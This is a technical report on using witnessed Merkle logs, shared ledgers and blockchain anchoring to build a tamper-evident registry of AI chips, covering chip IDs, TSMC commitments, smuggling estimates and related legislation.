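Under the 7-of-10 rule with four dishonest witnesses, the operator shows version A to three of the honest witnesses and version B to the other three. The four dishonest witnesses sign both, so each version gets seven signatures. With only three dishonest witnesses, the operator has to split seven honest ones between the two versions, so one version can get at most six signatures.

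If a log requires only a bare majority of witnesses, such as 2 of 3 or 3 of 5, the operator can create a split view with the help of one dishonest witness. If it requires less than a majority, the operator can do so even when every witness is honest.

Dishonest witnesses can sign conflicting versions of the log or stall it by refusing to sign. To withstand f witnesses that may do either, plus s honest ones that are offline, a log needs at least 3f + 2s + 1 witnesses. Withstanding two dishonest and two offline witnesses would therefore require 11 in total, seven of which must sign each checkpoint. With no allowance for outages, the minimum is 3f + 1, as in other protocols for reaching agreement. Meiklejohn and colleagues proved that this arrangement works if every honest witness is always available, but they considered that unrealistic, so they simulated witnesses that were online 85% to 99%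 of the time. With delays of 100 milliseconds per message, a new checkpoint reached enough witnesses in under half a second in two of their three settings. It took about three seconds in the third, which had few witnesses, a quarter of them dishonest, so the operator had to repeat its request until enough of them accepted the checkpoint.

The arithmetic assumes that witnesses decide independently. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a service for looking up people's encryption keys. The service accepts a checkpoint signed by any two of three witnesses, which belong to a Google team, the Swedish VPN company Mullvad and Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the keyserver. By the formula, Geomys could show a split view without an outside accomplice, since its own witness could sign both versions while Google's signed one and Mullvad's the other. This does little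 harm in the keyserver, which is a demonstration that uses test witnesses, but a chip registry should not count the operator's own witness.

Shared ownership causes the same problem. Rudberg (2026) reports in *Named policies for Sigsum* that the project's first standard policy for production use relies on three witnesses run by separate companies that share a parent. Rudberg acknowledges the weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses.

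### Monitors that read everything

Witnesses check only that a log's existing entries are never changed or removed, so they will sign a log full of false entries. Monitors download the whole log and look for those entries. In *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, Dowling, Günther and colleagues describe how Google employees used certificate logs to find certificates that Google had not requested for two of its subdomains. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued them on 14 September 2015. Google found them within three days, and they were revoked at once. A monitor of a chip registry could similarly look for a chip with two holders at the same time, and a manufacturer could look for recorded sales that it never made.

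A monitor can protect the buyer only if both see the same log. They may require different numbers of witness signatures. A client might accept any three of ten witnesses so that it can keep working during outages. Valsorda warns that the operator must then regularly give monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten. Any group of three and any group of eight share at least one witness, which has checked both the client's version of the log and the monitor's. If the only shared witness is dishonest, the protection fails. Tolerating one dishonest witness would require nine signatures.

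The operator could also show a monitor an old checkpoint from before the suspicious entry. Valsorda left this gap in the first version of the keyserver's monitoring tool and closed it with about 15 lines of code that check the dates on the cosignatures.

### What cryptographers have proved

Dowling and colleagues turned the aims of Certificate Transparency into four precise properties and proved that it has all of them:

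- A dishonest operator cannot present two different lists of entries for the same root.
- It cannot produce a valid inclusion proof for an entry that is missing from the list it presents for that root.
- It cannot produce a valid consistency proof between two roots if the older list is not the beginning of the newer one.
- A dishonest monitor cannot frame an honest operator for omitting an entry that the operator promised to include and did include.

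The proofs show that anyone who broke one of the first three properties would have found two inputs with the same hash. The protection against framing also requires that nobody can forge the operator's signature. Crosby and Wallach had proved related results, but assumed that every root came from an actual list of entries. Dowling and colleagues dropped that assumption, which matters because a dishonest operator can sign any 32 bytes.

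None of these properties rules out the distributor's two versions, which have different roots and no consistency proof between them. Dowling and colleagues rely on gossip to bring such roots together. Their model leaves out failures to act, and it does not cover false entries because it does not represent what entries mean.

Meiklejohn and colleagues proved that an operator cannot show different versions to a client and to a monitor with a full copy of the log if both get their checkpoints through the same set of witnesses. The proof assumes a sound hash function, unforgeable signatures, and a threshold high enough for the number of dishonest witnesses. They left open how to replace witnesses safely, which a registry meant to last for decades would have to do.

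### How websites and witness networks do this today

Certificate Transparency still depends mainly on having several logs. Laurie and colleagues wrote in a 2021 draft that clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party because of split views. Browsers reduce this trust by requiring more than one log. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires signed promises from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Until April 2022, one of the logs had to belong to Google (O'Brien, 2022, *Chrome CT Policy Update*).

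Google Chrome also requires operators to report organisational changes that affect their independence, and tests whether new logs are append-only and consistent. A browser company can impose such rules because a log it rejects loses most of its value. Nobody has comparable power over chip registries yet. Using several logs suits certificates better than chips, because a website owner can spot a false certificate in any public log, whereas a chip registry must keep a single record of who holds each chip now.

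Newer logs use witnesses instead. The Witness Network, a public project, keeps a shared list of logs, and participating witnesses add the listed logs automatically. Much of this is still being tested. As of April 2026, Google offered witnesses for development and staging (the last step before normal service) and was still preparing one for production. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* listed a similar set in June 2026, with its production witness under construction. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 dedicated devices that trusted custodians keep in different places. One Google team is responsible for all of them, so they make outages less likely but add less independence than 15 devices run by separate organizations would.

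Witnesses can sign in two formats. An Ed25519 cosignature is 72 bytes, including the timestamp. The newer ML-DSA-44 format takes 2,428 bytes but resists attacks by quantum computers, and *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends it for new systems. Seven cosignatures would add about 500 bytes to a chip's paperwork in the older format and 17 kilobytes in the newer one. For records that may be needed as evidence in court in 20 years, quantum resistance seems worth the larger size.

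### Who could witness a registry shared by rival states

Two rival governments have to require some of the same witness signatures. If each relied only on its own witness, as it might want to, the operator could send version A of the log to one witness and version B to the other, and both would sign honestly without noticing anything.

Under the simplest rule, each government runs one witness and every verifier requires both signatures. A split view would then need both governments to cheat together, which rivals have little reason to do. However, either government could stop the log by refusing to sign.

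A larger group makes a walkout less damaging. Suppose two governments run three witnesses each, neutral bodies run four, and seven of the ten must sign. One government's three witnesses cannot produce a split view unless a neutral one joins them. If that government withdraws all three, the other seven can continue, but only while all seven are online. The neutral witnesses might come from an international inspectorate, standards institutes in third countries or companies that already run certificate logs. They would need firmer commitments than most of today's witnesses, which often run on a best-effort basis.

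The rule that requires both governments to sign seems better for a treaty, because everyone notices a stalled log at once, while a split view may never be detected. The governments could still record entries during a dispute and treat them as provisional until both witnesses sign.

Neither government has to show its entries to the other's witness, which receives only roots and proofs. The government running the witness can still see how many entries the log contains and how fast it grows, which could reveal a chip maker's sales volume. Consensus among several operators and anchoring in a public blockchain can also prevent or expose split views, but they have different drawbacks.

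### Facilities that no witness can reach

*PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) proposes a log format for AI systems and robots that work offline, for example in a military data centre with no outside connection or in a place with no signal. The records form a hash chain. Each has a readable header of at least 156 bytes and a body that may be encrypted, so an auditor without clearance can check that the chain is intact without reading what the system did.

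The draft treats three questions separately rather than combining them into a single "valid" result. Anyone with the file can check whether the chain is internally consistent. Checking whether it is complete requires a copy of its latest hash, kept outside the log. In the draft's test data, a chain missing its last record still passes the internal check, and the loss is detected only by comparing the chain with the saved hash. Checking whether the history existed at a given time requires evidence from an outside party, which a facility without a witness cannot supply.

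The owner of the device could discard the whole chain, start a new one and present the device as new. A security chip that signs the records would not prevent this, because it would sign the new chain too. A hardware counter that cannot be reset would expose the restart, but not every device has one. Sparysh and Verteletskyi accept this limit and require honest reporting of it. If the facility later publishes a hash, a verifier who has checked the receipt may count the records covered by the hash as witnessed, and should report the rest separately.

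A secret facility might still allow a 32-byte hash to leave on paper, since it reveals nothing useful about encrypted records. An inspector who visits each month could copy down the latest hash and check at the next visit that the chain still contains it. The owner could then rewrite only the records made since the previous visit without detection. If two rival states send separate inspectors, the facility could show each a different chain, so the inspectors would have to compare their hashes afterwards.

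## Shared ledgers and blockchains compared with a log run by one operator

Witnesses and inspectors who compare hashes can catch an operator who forks a log, but the operator still decides which entries go in and in what order. In a shared ledger, or distributed ledger, no single party makes that decision. Several organisations keep copies of the record and must agree on the next entries before those entries count. A blockchain is the best-known kind of shared ledger. It groups entries into blocks, each containing the hash of the previous block, so the record is a hash chain. It adds to a Merkle log the agreement between organisations, which computer scientists call consensus.

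### A permissioned ledger step by step

Only admitted members can write to a permissioned ledger. Hyperledger Fabric, a widely used open-source framework for building them, processes each transaction in stages. Suppose a chip maker sells chip 4471 to cloud firm C and then sells it again to cloud firm D.

1. The makers, cloud firms and governments agree who belongs, and each member receives a signing key.
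2. The maker sends the proposed transfer to C to the members whose approval the rules require, for example the buyer and one government. These endorsers run the ledger's rules (a program called a smart contract) on their own copies, find that the maker holds the chip, and sign the result. The maker does the same with the transfer to D, which also passes because the first sale is not yet on the ledger.
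3. The maker submits both endorsed transfers to an ordering service, which the members run together. It puts them in a single sequence, with C first, and packs them into a block.
4. Every member checks the block. The transfer to C is valid. The transfer to D fails, because the record of chip 4471 has changed since the endorsers looked at it.

A plain Merkle log would accept both sales and leave a monitor to find the conflict later.

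Malicious members could tell half the group that C came first and the other half that D did. The usual defence is a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, which works as long as fewer than one third of the members are malicious. With ten members, it tolerates up to three malicious ones, and seven members must vote for each block. The arithmetic is the same for a log that requires seven of ten witnesses.

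Zhang mentions a design that raises the limit on dishonest members from one third to one half and reduces speed by about 4%. It gives each member a trusted component with an append-only memory, which makes it hard for a member to send conflicting messages to the others. Rival governments would then have to agree on who makes the component. Some permissioned ledgers have a lower limit than one third. Until version 3.0 in 2024, Fabric's standard ordering services could tolerate members that crashed but not dishonest ones.

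### Public blockchains

A public blockchain has no membership list, so one person could cast thousands of votes under different names. Bitcoin prevents this by tying influence to computing power, and Ethereum by tying it to currency deposited by participants called validators. To rewrite an old Bitcoin block, an attacker must redo the computation for that block and all later ones faster than everyone else extends the chain, which in practice takes most of the network's computing power. To rewrite an old block on Ethereum, validators with at least a third of the deposits would have to vote for two conflicting histories, and they would forfeit those deposits.

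A chip registry could run entirely on a public blockchain, with a smart contract that accepts a transfer only from the current holder. No government or company in the registry could then stop or edit it. However, competitors could read every sale, and a permanent public record may conflict with legal duties to erase personal data. Encrypting the entries would hide the sales, but a simple contract could then not check who holds the chip.

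### Anchoring only the root

Anchoring avoids this problem by keeping the entries in an ordinary log and publishing only its root on the chain. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a procedure for purchases by AI agents. Each participant hashes its events, collects them for 60 seconds by default, sorts them by a fixed rule and builds a Merkle tree. It then publishes the root with a batch number and its own identifier. Building a tree of 50,000 events took 47 milliseconds. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) uses much the same method to anchor records of how a model used its training data.

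Srivastava's design would need a change before it could be used to count chips. It fills incomplete trees by repeating the last entry, and the published record omits the number of entries, so a verifier cannot tell from that record whether a repeated entry is real or padding. Beshane's prototype avoids this ambiguity by signing the number of entries.

An anchor shows the latest date on which an entry could have been created. If a root appears in a block on 31 March, every entry under that root existed by then. The precision depends on the chain's clock. Bitcoin's software accepts blocks dated up to two hours in the future, so its dates are precise enough to date a chip sale but not to order events that happened within an hour of each other.

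Like Haber and Stornetta's time-stamps, an anchor does not show the earliest date an entry could have been written. Including the hash of a recent block in the entry would show that it was written after that block, since nobody could have known the hash earlier, though the sale the entry describes could still be older.

An anchor also does not show that only one log exists. The distributor with two versions of the registry could anchor root A from one account and root B from another, then direct the inspector to the first and the buyer to the second. Both would find a genuine root with the correct date. To prevent this, the verifiers must agree in advance on one place to look, such as a smart contract that accepts only one root per hour from the registry's key. They must also check consistency proofs between successive roots, because the chain will store any 32 bytes it receives.

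### The same chip registry under four designs

Suppose three chip makers, three cloud firms and two governments want a common registry. Each company has one vote and each government has two, for a total of ten votes. In the design with witnesses, the same parties supply ten witnesses, and verifiers require seven signatures.

| | One operator with witnesses | Permissioned ledger | Every entry on a public chain | One operator, root anchored hourly |
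|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stall it | The operator, or four witnesses | Any four votes | No registry member, though the chain's validators could delay entries | The operator |
| Who can rewrite accepted entries | The operator with seven witnesses | Seven votes | Only attackers strong enough to rewrite the chain | The operator until the next anchor; afterwards verifiers can detect it |
| Who sees the entries | The operator and those it admits; witnesses see only roots | Usually all members, unless they set up private channels | Everyone | The operator and those it admits; the public sees only roots |
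| What each write costs | A few hashes and a share of one round of signatures | Endorsements, a vote on each block and a copy for each member | One network fee | A few hashes and a share of one network fee |

Where seven votes can rewrite the record, the remaining members still hold the old version with its signatures, which is evidence against the seven who voted for the change. A split view still takes only four dishonest members or witnesses.

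Network fees change with demand and differ between chains. Srivastava considers Ethereum and the cheaper networks built on it the natural choice for anchoring, and describes Bitcoin as more secure but more expensive. The number of transactions affects the total cost more than the choice of chain does. At an assumed fee of $1 per transaction, a registry with a million transfers a year would pay $1 million a year to record them individually on the chain. Anchoring the log every minute would cost $525,600 a year, every hour $8,760 and every day $365, however many transfers the log contained. Chips take days to ship, so hourly or daily anchors seem sufficient.

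The table treats the ten votes as independent, but they may not be, because a government can pressure companies in its jurisdiction. If two of the makers and all three cloud firms are based in one country, its government might control seven votes, enough to write the ledger alone. More generally, if every member belongs to one of two rival blocs, one bloc has at least half the votes, well above the one-third limit. Keeping both blocs below a third requires neutral members with more than a third of the votes, such as four of ten. A consensus ledger therefore still needs neutral parties that both governments accept.

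### Trials in nuclear accounting, shipping and databases

The closest precedent for a chip registry is SLAFKA, a prototype ledger for nuclear material. It was launched in March 2020 by STUK (Finland's nuclear regulator), the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center (a Washington think tank). Finland is preparing to bury spent fuel more than 400 metres underground, where inspectors will no longer be able to examine it, so the records have to remain reliable for a century. In the Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control*, a STUK official says that a blockchain would let authorities verify that registered data is "correct and unchanged". The project's own report agrees that a blockchain can show data is unchanged, but not that it is correct, because wrong data on a blockchain is still wrong and inspectors still have to visit.

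SLAFKA ran on Hyperledger Fabric with three fictional facilities and three fictional regulators. A facility that shipped a batch marked it as in transit, and the transfer was complete only when the recipient confirmed receipt. The recipient could not alter the recorded weight on arrival and had to enter any difference as a separate remeasurement. Every transaction cancelled the regulator's earlier verification mark. The Stimson Center expected that inspectors could see changes as facilities entered them, instead of waiting 30 to 60 days for a report.

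The SLAFKA prototype did not test the main benefit of a shared ledger, because only the member proposing a transaction endorsed it. In theory, a facility could have approved its own invalid transfer. The team left out stricter rules partly because nobody had worked out who should endorse which transactions in nuclear accounting. The team also had no security requirements to meet. The pandemic prevented an in-person demonstration to Euratom, the European nuclear authority whose participation Finland would need. SLAFKA showed that existing reporting rules fit on a ledger, but not that the ledger would withstand a dishonest member. A chip registry would also face the unanswered question of who should endorse which transactions.

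TradeLens got much further. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, and IBM announced the platform in 2018 to replace the paperwork of container shipping. According to IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020), two of Maersk's largest competitors agreed to act as validators on the platform's blockchain, which ran on IBM's cloud. Gronholt-Pedersen (2022), in *Maersk, IBM Discontinue Shipping Blockchain Platform*, reported that Maersk and IBM would close it by the end of March 2023. Maersk said the platform was viable but had not achieved "full global industry collaboration" and could not meet its financial targets as an independent business.

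Consensus software could let rival shipping lines help run the record, but it could not make the rest of the industry join or pay. A chip registry would probably need a law requiring companies to report, since those with something to hide have even less reason to volunteer than the shipping lines did.

Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) had a different weakness, which was that it depended on a single operator. Amazon Web Services (AWS) ran it for customers who wanted a hash-chained history of their data without building one. AWS ended support on 31 July 2025. A customer who had built applications on QLDB asked for the reason in a company forum post, *Why has aws decided to abandon?*, but the reply gave only the closing date.

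AWS's *Replace Amazon QLDB with Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL for audit use cases* recommends an ordinary database that copies each change into audit tables, and acknowledges that users with the right permissions can modify those tables. Vanhove (2024), in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL*, points out that the replacement lacks cryptographic verification. Vanhove works for Microsoft, which sells a competing product, but the AWS text supports this point. Customers could export the QLDB journal before the service closed. A registry meant to last for decades should routinely export its entries and roots in a format that other software can check.

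### Whether a chip registry needs a shared ledger

A shared ledger makes sense when no single operator is acceptable to everyone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central registry that a new international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could oversee. If the United States and China could not agree on such a body and one of them ran the registry instead, it could refuse or delay the other's entries. Witnesses would not prevent this, because they sign only what the operator gives them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) similarly objects that customers can rely on an AWS logging service only when AWS is not a party to the dispute. On a well-designed shared ledger, if one member tries to block an entry, other members can submit it.

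*Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) goes further and calls a blockchain strictly necessary against an insider who controls all the central infrastructure, because the insider could omit entries before they reach a log. But the insider could also omit them before they reach a blockchain. For example, a maker hiding a sale is no more likely to report it to the ten members of a shared ledger than to one operator. The paper acknowledges that simpler logs may be better where the threat is lower.

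The argument against a shared ledger is that a witnessed log provides much the same evidence with a simpler system. It has the same voting thresholds, but each witness stores a checkpoint instead of a full copy of everyone's sales. *BVI* (2026), which describes a system for checking identity claims, uses a public ledger but calls append-only logs "a genuine alternative". It chooses the ledger to avoid a separate log operator, not because only a blockchain can provide an auditable history.

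A ledger can also refuse to record the second sale of chip 4471. This is valuable for digital money because a bitcoin exists only as a ledger entry, so a rejected payment has no effect. But a chip works just as well after the ledger rejects its sale, and the members still need an inspector to find out where it went.

Two governments could avoid both a single operator and a consensus protocol if each kept a log of the chips on its own territory and acted as a witness for the other's log. A cross-border transfer would count only when the sender's log recorded the shipment and the recipient's log recorded its arrival, as in SLAFKA. Either government could still refuse to record a transfer, but the other log would show the unmatched shipment. For a first agreement, this seems preferable to a ten-member ledger because each side keeps its own entries and fewer parties have to be recruited. A ledger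 becomes more attractive if many countries join and chips move among them often, since matching records between every pair of logs would become tedious.

### What European law presumes about a ledger

A court also has to decide how much weight to give the record. Under the European Union's revised eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic identification and services such as digital signatures, courts must presume that the records in a "qualified electronic ledger" are intact and in their correct, unique order. A company that disputes the order of two chip transfers would therefore have to produce evidence against the ledger, instead of waiting for the other side to prove that it is sound. A court may not reject a ledger without this status as evidence merely because it is electronic or unqualified.

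A ledger qualifies only if one or more providers approved by a national supervisor create and manage it. It must also establish where each record came from, keep the records in a single sequence and make later changes immediately detectable. Bitcoin has no such provider, so anchoring a root there is not enough by itself to obtain the presumption.

The regulation does not require a blockchain, so a Merkle log with one approved operator could qualify. The European Commission's technical rules of December 2025, *eIDAS: Qualified electronic ledgers*, call for hash lists or hash trees with SHA-256 or a comparable function, and for signatures from the users who submit records. Providers must describe a consensus mechanism only "where applicable", and distributed ledgers must meet additional standards. The specification from the European standards body CEN (2026) also covers both centralised and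 distributed ledgers.

The presumption covers the order and integrity of entries. It doesn't cover whether a sale took place or the clock time of an entry, which the regulation handles through a separate service, the qualified time stamp. The regulation doesn't bind courts outside the EU, so a registry that includes the United States or China would need its own agreement on what the log proves in a dispute.

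## Recording which AI chips exist and who holds them

A registry entry is useful only if an inspector can tell which chip it refers to. Serial-number labels are unreliable because they can be removed, but the factory can put a much better identifier inside the silicon.

### The identifier inside the chip

Factories make processors on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the same circuit, called dies. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 60 dies the size of an Nvidia H100, and factories usually handle wafers in lots of 25. While testing the dies on the wafer, the factory can burn an electronic chip ID into each one. According to nacicankaya, this ID typically contains the lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer.

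The factory writes the ID in one-time fuses. Each fuse stores one bit, for example 0 if intact and 1 if blown, and no electrical signal can restore a blown fuse. A smuggler who could reach the fuses might change 0101 to 0111, but not to 0100. The smuggler could therefore destroy a stolen chip's ID but could not easily replace it with the ID of a chosen legitimate chip. Designers can also make such changes obvious by storing the number of intact ID fuses next to the ID. Blowing more ID fuses lowers the true number, and blowing fuses in the stored number can only raise the stored number, so the two no longer match.

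To write an ID of their choice, smugglers would have to dissolve the chip's package with acid, rebuild the fuses with a focused ion beam and package the chip again. Laboratories can look for signs of repackaging. nacicankaya expects they could also find traces of the acid, but found no published work showing this.

An inspector reads the ID through the chip's test port, known as JTAG, by connecting a standard adapter to four or five contacts on the circuit board. This doesn't require opening the chip's package, but manufacturers often lock test ports on finished products, so inspectors may need the chip designer's help.

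Reading an ID does not prove that the chip is genuine, because a dummy board with a cheap microcontroller could send a copied ID through its test port. A secret signing key inside the chip lets an inspector detect such a fake. Nvidia has put these keys in its data-centre chips since the H100 and certifies the matching public keys. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector checks the signature. A dummy board cannot produce a valid signature without the key.

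Someone still has to record which key belongs to which die and board. The best time is the final board test, when all three are on the same bench. The entry might read:

```
die:     lot N7K203, wafer 14, position (5, 3)
board:   serial 1650-004471
key:     hash of the chip's public key
signed:  board maker
```

Nvidia's B200 joins two dies in one package, so its entry would need two die IDs. The registry also has to state whether it counts dies or packages, or its totals will be wrong by a factor of two.

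### One accelerator from wafer test to destruction

Here are the entries that a registry could hold for chip 4471, the accelerator in the earlier examples.

| Step | What the entry records | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Die ID, and whether the die passed | Factory |
| End of the batch | Root of a Merkle tree over every die ID in the batch | Factory |
| Packaging | Die ID, package marking, and any dies scrapped | Packaging company |
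| Board assembly | Die ID, board serial number and public key | Board maker |
| Sale | Buyer and intended location | Chip designer and buyer |
| Installation | Server serial number, data centre and date | Data centre |
| Transfer | New holder and new location | Giver and receiver |
| Failure | Fault, repair shop, and ID of any replacement | Holder and repair shop |
| Destruction | ID as read just before destruction, and method | Holder and an independent observer |

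The factory should record dies that fail the wafer test as well as those that pass. Otherwise a dishonest employee could report good dies as scrap, have them packaged elsewhere and sell chips that are not in the registry.

The giver and receiver both sign each transfer, as with a delivery receipt. nacicankaya credits the idea to Zhang and Guin, who showed in 2019 how each company in the supply chain could sign the chip ID together with its handoff. The chip stays on the giver's account until the receiver signs, so the giver has a reason to insist on a signature. The receiver has a reason not to sign for 100 chips when the crate contains 90, because it will have to account for them later. A shell company set up for smuggling will sign regardless of what arrives, but the registry then lists it as the last holder.

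If a repair shop replaces the chip on a faulty board, the board may keep its serial number. A registry that tracked only board numbers would not record the replacement or where the old chip went.

Destruction is probably the easiest step to fake. A holder who has sold 500 chips to a smuggler can report that they burned out and were shredded. Before any chips are shredded, the observer should read each ID and preferably get a signature from each working chip. A broken chip cannot sign, so the observer can only match its markings, and perhaps its ID, to the records.

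### The proposal that TSMC commit to its records now

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, is well placed to start such a registry. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC build a Merkle tree over the IDs of AI chips it has already made and publish the root, then publish a new root whenever it adds a batch. The IDs and the size of each batch would remain secret, though TSMC could show them to inspectors with security clearance if necessary. TSMC would have to salt the IDs, because otherwise anyone who knew the number of a manufacturing lot could find all the IDs in it by hashing about 1,500 combinations of wafer and position.

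One reason for the proposal is nacicankaya's worry about insiders who edit inventory records. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of its 2-nanometre manufacturing process. Investigators found that they had taken more than 1,000 photographs of confidential material on TSMC screens. Changing a database unnoticed is much harder than photographing a screen, but publishing a root would cost TSMC almost nothing.

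TSMC's first root would be more credible if the company published it years before any dispute over hidden chips. If TSMC published it during a dispute, one side could argue that the other had already pressured the company into changing the list. An early root could also support an international agreement on AI, because inspectors can't estimate how much computing power remains hidden unless they know how many chips exist. nacicankaya thinks that with a list from TSMC, neither the United States nor China would have to trust a company that the other controls, though China might not regard a Taiwanese company with mostly American customers as neutral.

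Outsiders cannot count the chips until TSMC hands over the lists, but TSMC cannot use this secrecy to shorten the list later without inspectors noticing. Inspectors who receive all the IDs and salts in a batch can check them against the published root. If TSMC has published 52 roots and hands over 51 lists, the inspectors know that one is missing.

The proposal depends on an archive whose existence nacicankaya infers from industry practice, without confirmation from TSMC. The inference is plausible because factories use such records to trace defects, but the archive may be less complete than the proposal assumes.

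The archive could also have been false from the start. nacicankaya considers this contrived, because someone would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much reason to want it, without any whistleblower noticing. That argument is fairly strong for chips made years ago but weaker for chips made after TSMC starts publishing roots, because anyone planning secret production will then know to keep the dies off the list.

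A list of chip IDs could be accurate even if the customer records attached to it were wrong. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A commitment made at the time would have preserved the front companies' names but not revealed that Huawei was behind the orders.

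TSMC also isn't the only manufacturer. CSIS puts TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at over 90% as of 2023, but that excludes, among others, the AI chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei. A treaty would need similar commitments from those factories. TSMC could still go ahead alone, and there seems little reason to wait.

### Apple's ledger of Google's hardware

Apple already keeps an append-only record of AI hardware, for a different purpose. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. In 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would run outside Apple's data centres for the first time, on Google Cloud machines with Nvidia and Intel processors. Apple maintains a cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service's fleet.

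The ledger defends against supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a machine or replaces it before it enters service, for example to copy users' private requests. A replacement machine with its own identity would be missing from the ledger. An attacker could instead tamper with a listed machine or steal its key. Apple addresses part of this risk by requiring evidence from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data. A stolen Nvidia key, for example, would not be enough on its own to make a compromised machine look genuine.

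Apple did not specify in the announcement what each entry contains or who can query the ledger. It promised to give outside researchers the service's software and access to live machines, and to publish more technical detail in its security guide. If only Apple can check the ledger, it helps Apple detect tampering by suppliers or Google employees, but users still have to trust Apple.

Chip registries can use the same technique, but tracking chips for export control is harder. Apple needs to know that every machine handling its users' data is on the list, and it can withhold data from machines that aren't. If a listed server disappears, privacy does not suffer as long as the server no longer receives requests. For export control, the disappearance matters because the missing chips will still work for whoever has them.

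### Finding the chips that are missing

A registry becomes useful when someone compares its totals with the chips that inspectors can find:

chips made − chips destroyed − chips located = chips unaccounted for.

Suppose a designer orders 100,000 accelerators. It sells 60,000 to cloud firm C and 40,000 to a reseller, which sells 30,000 of them to cloud firm D. A year later, inspectors read the accelerators' IDs at C, D and the reseller.

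| Holder | Received | Passed on | Destroyed | Should hold | Located | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm C | 60,000 | 0 | 1,200 | 58,800 | 58,790 | 10 |
| Cloud firm D | 30,000 | 0 | 300 | 29,700 | 29,695 | 5 |
| Reseller | 40,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 6,500 | 3,500 |

For the whole batch, 100,000 − 1,500 − 94,985 = 3,515 chips are unaccounted for. The signed transfers show that the reseller was the last to sign for 3,500 of them, so that is where to look. The other 15 could be clerical errors. Nuclear inspectors have to allow for measurement error when they account for powders and liquids, but chips can be counted exactly, so even a small difference should have an explanation.

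Inspectors need to record IDs as well as totals. The reseller could borrow 3,500 chips from cloud firm D after the inspectors finished there, and a count at the reseller would then find all 10,000. If the inspectors had recorded IDs, the same 3,500 IDs would appear at both companies.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that prosecutors have tied to a smuggling case, shows how hard it is to trace chips without such records. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites investigative reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued company servers equivalent to about 86,000, a gap of about 50,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and chips in storage, in transit or at sites outside the catalogue could explain part of the gap. Epoch AI therefore accepts that possibly none of the missing chips went to China.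 Signed transfer records would have either identified the next holder of each missing chip or shown that Megaspeed still had to account for it.

A new registry has to deal with the chips already in use, since smugglers could pass off a newly diverted chip as an old one that nobody had to register. Epoch AI's figures imply a worldwide stock equivalent to roughly 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. An archive of TSMC's past production would let inspectors look up the ID of any unregistered chip and find out when TSMC made it.

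### How many chips have been smuggled

Without reconciliation, researchers have to estimate the number of smuggled chips from known cases. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

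The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be 375,000 if that were 80% of all smuggling, or 3 million if it were 10%. Epoch AI considers detection rates across this range, with a median of 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also reduces its estimate because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

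Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from the buyers' side by multiplying the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. This gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. The agreement is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled the black market in much the same way as CNAS.

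A registry could replace the guessed detection rate with a count. If inspectors had located all but 200,000 of the registered chips, smugglers could have diverted at most 200,000 of them, assuming the entries for located and destroyed chips were true.

Getting such a count would require reports from many companies. A chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also identified university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia as active routes to China.

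### From registry proposals to a bill in Congress

Researchers have proposed registries for AI chips since at least 2023, when Yonadav Shavit suggested a directory of chip owners as a way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended combining a central registry with technical checks of where chips are. A 2025 proposal would put a registry under an international body.

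The United States may soon have the legal basis for a record of AI chips and who holds them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect chip smuggling, and supporters later sought to add it to the annual defence bill. Representative Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) that would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of covered chips, including each chip's location and current end user. The department could also require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing exported chips to supply the information.

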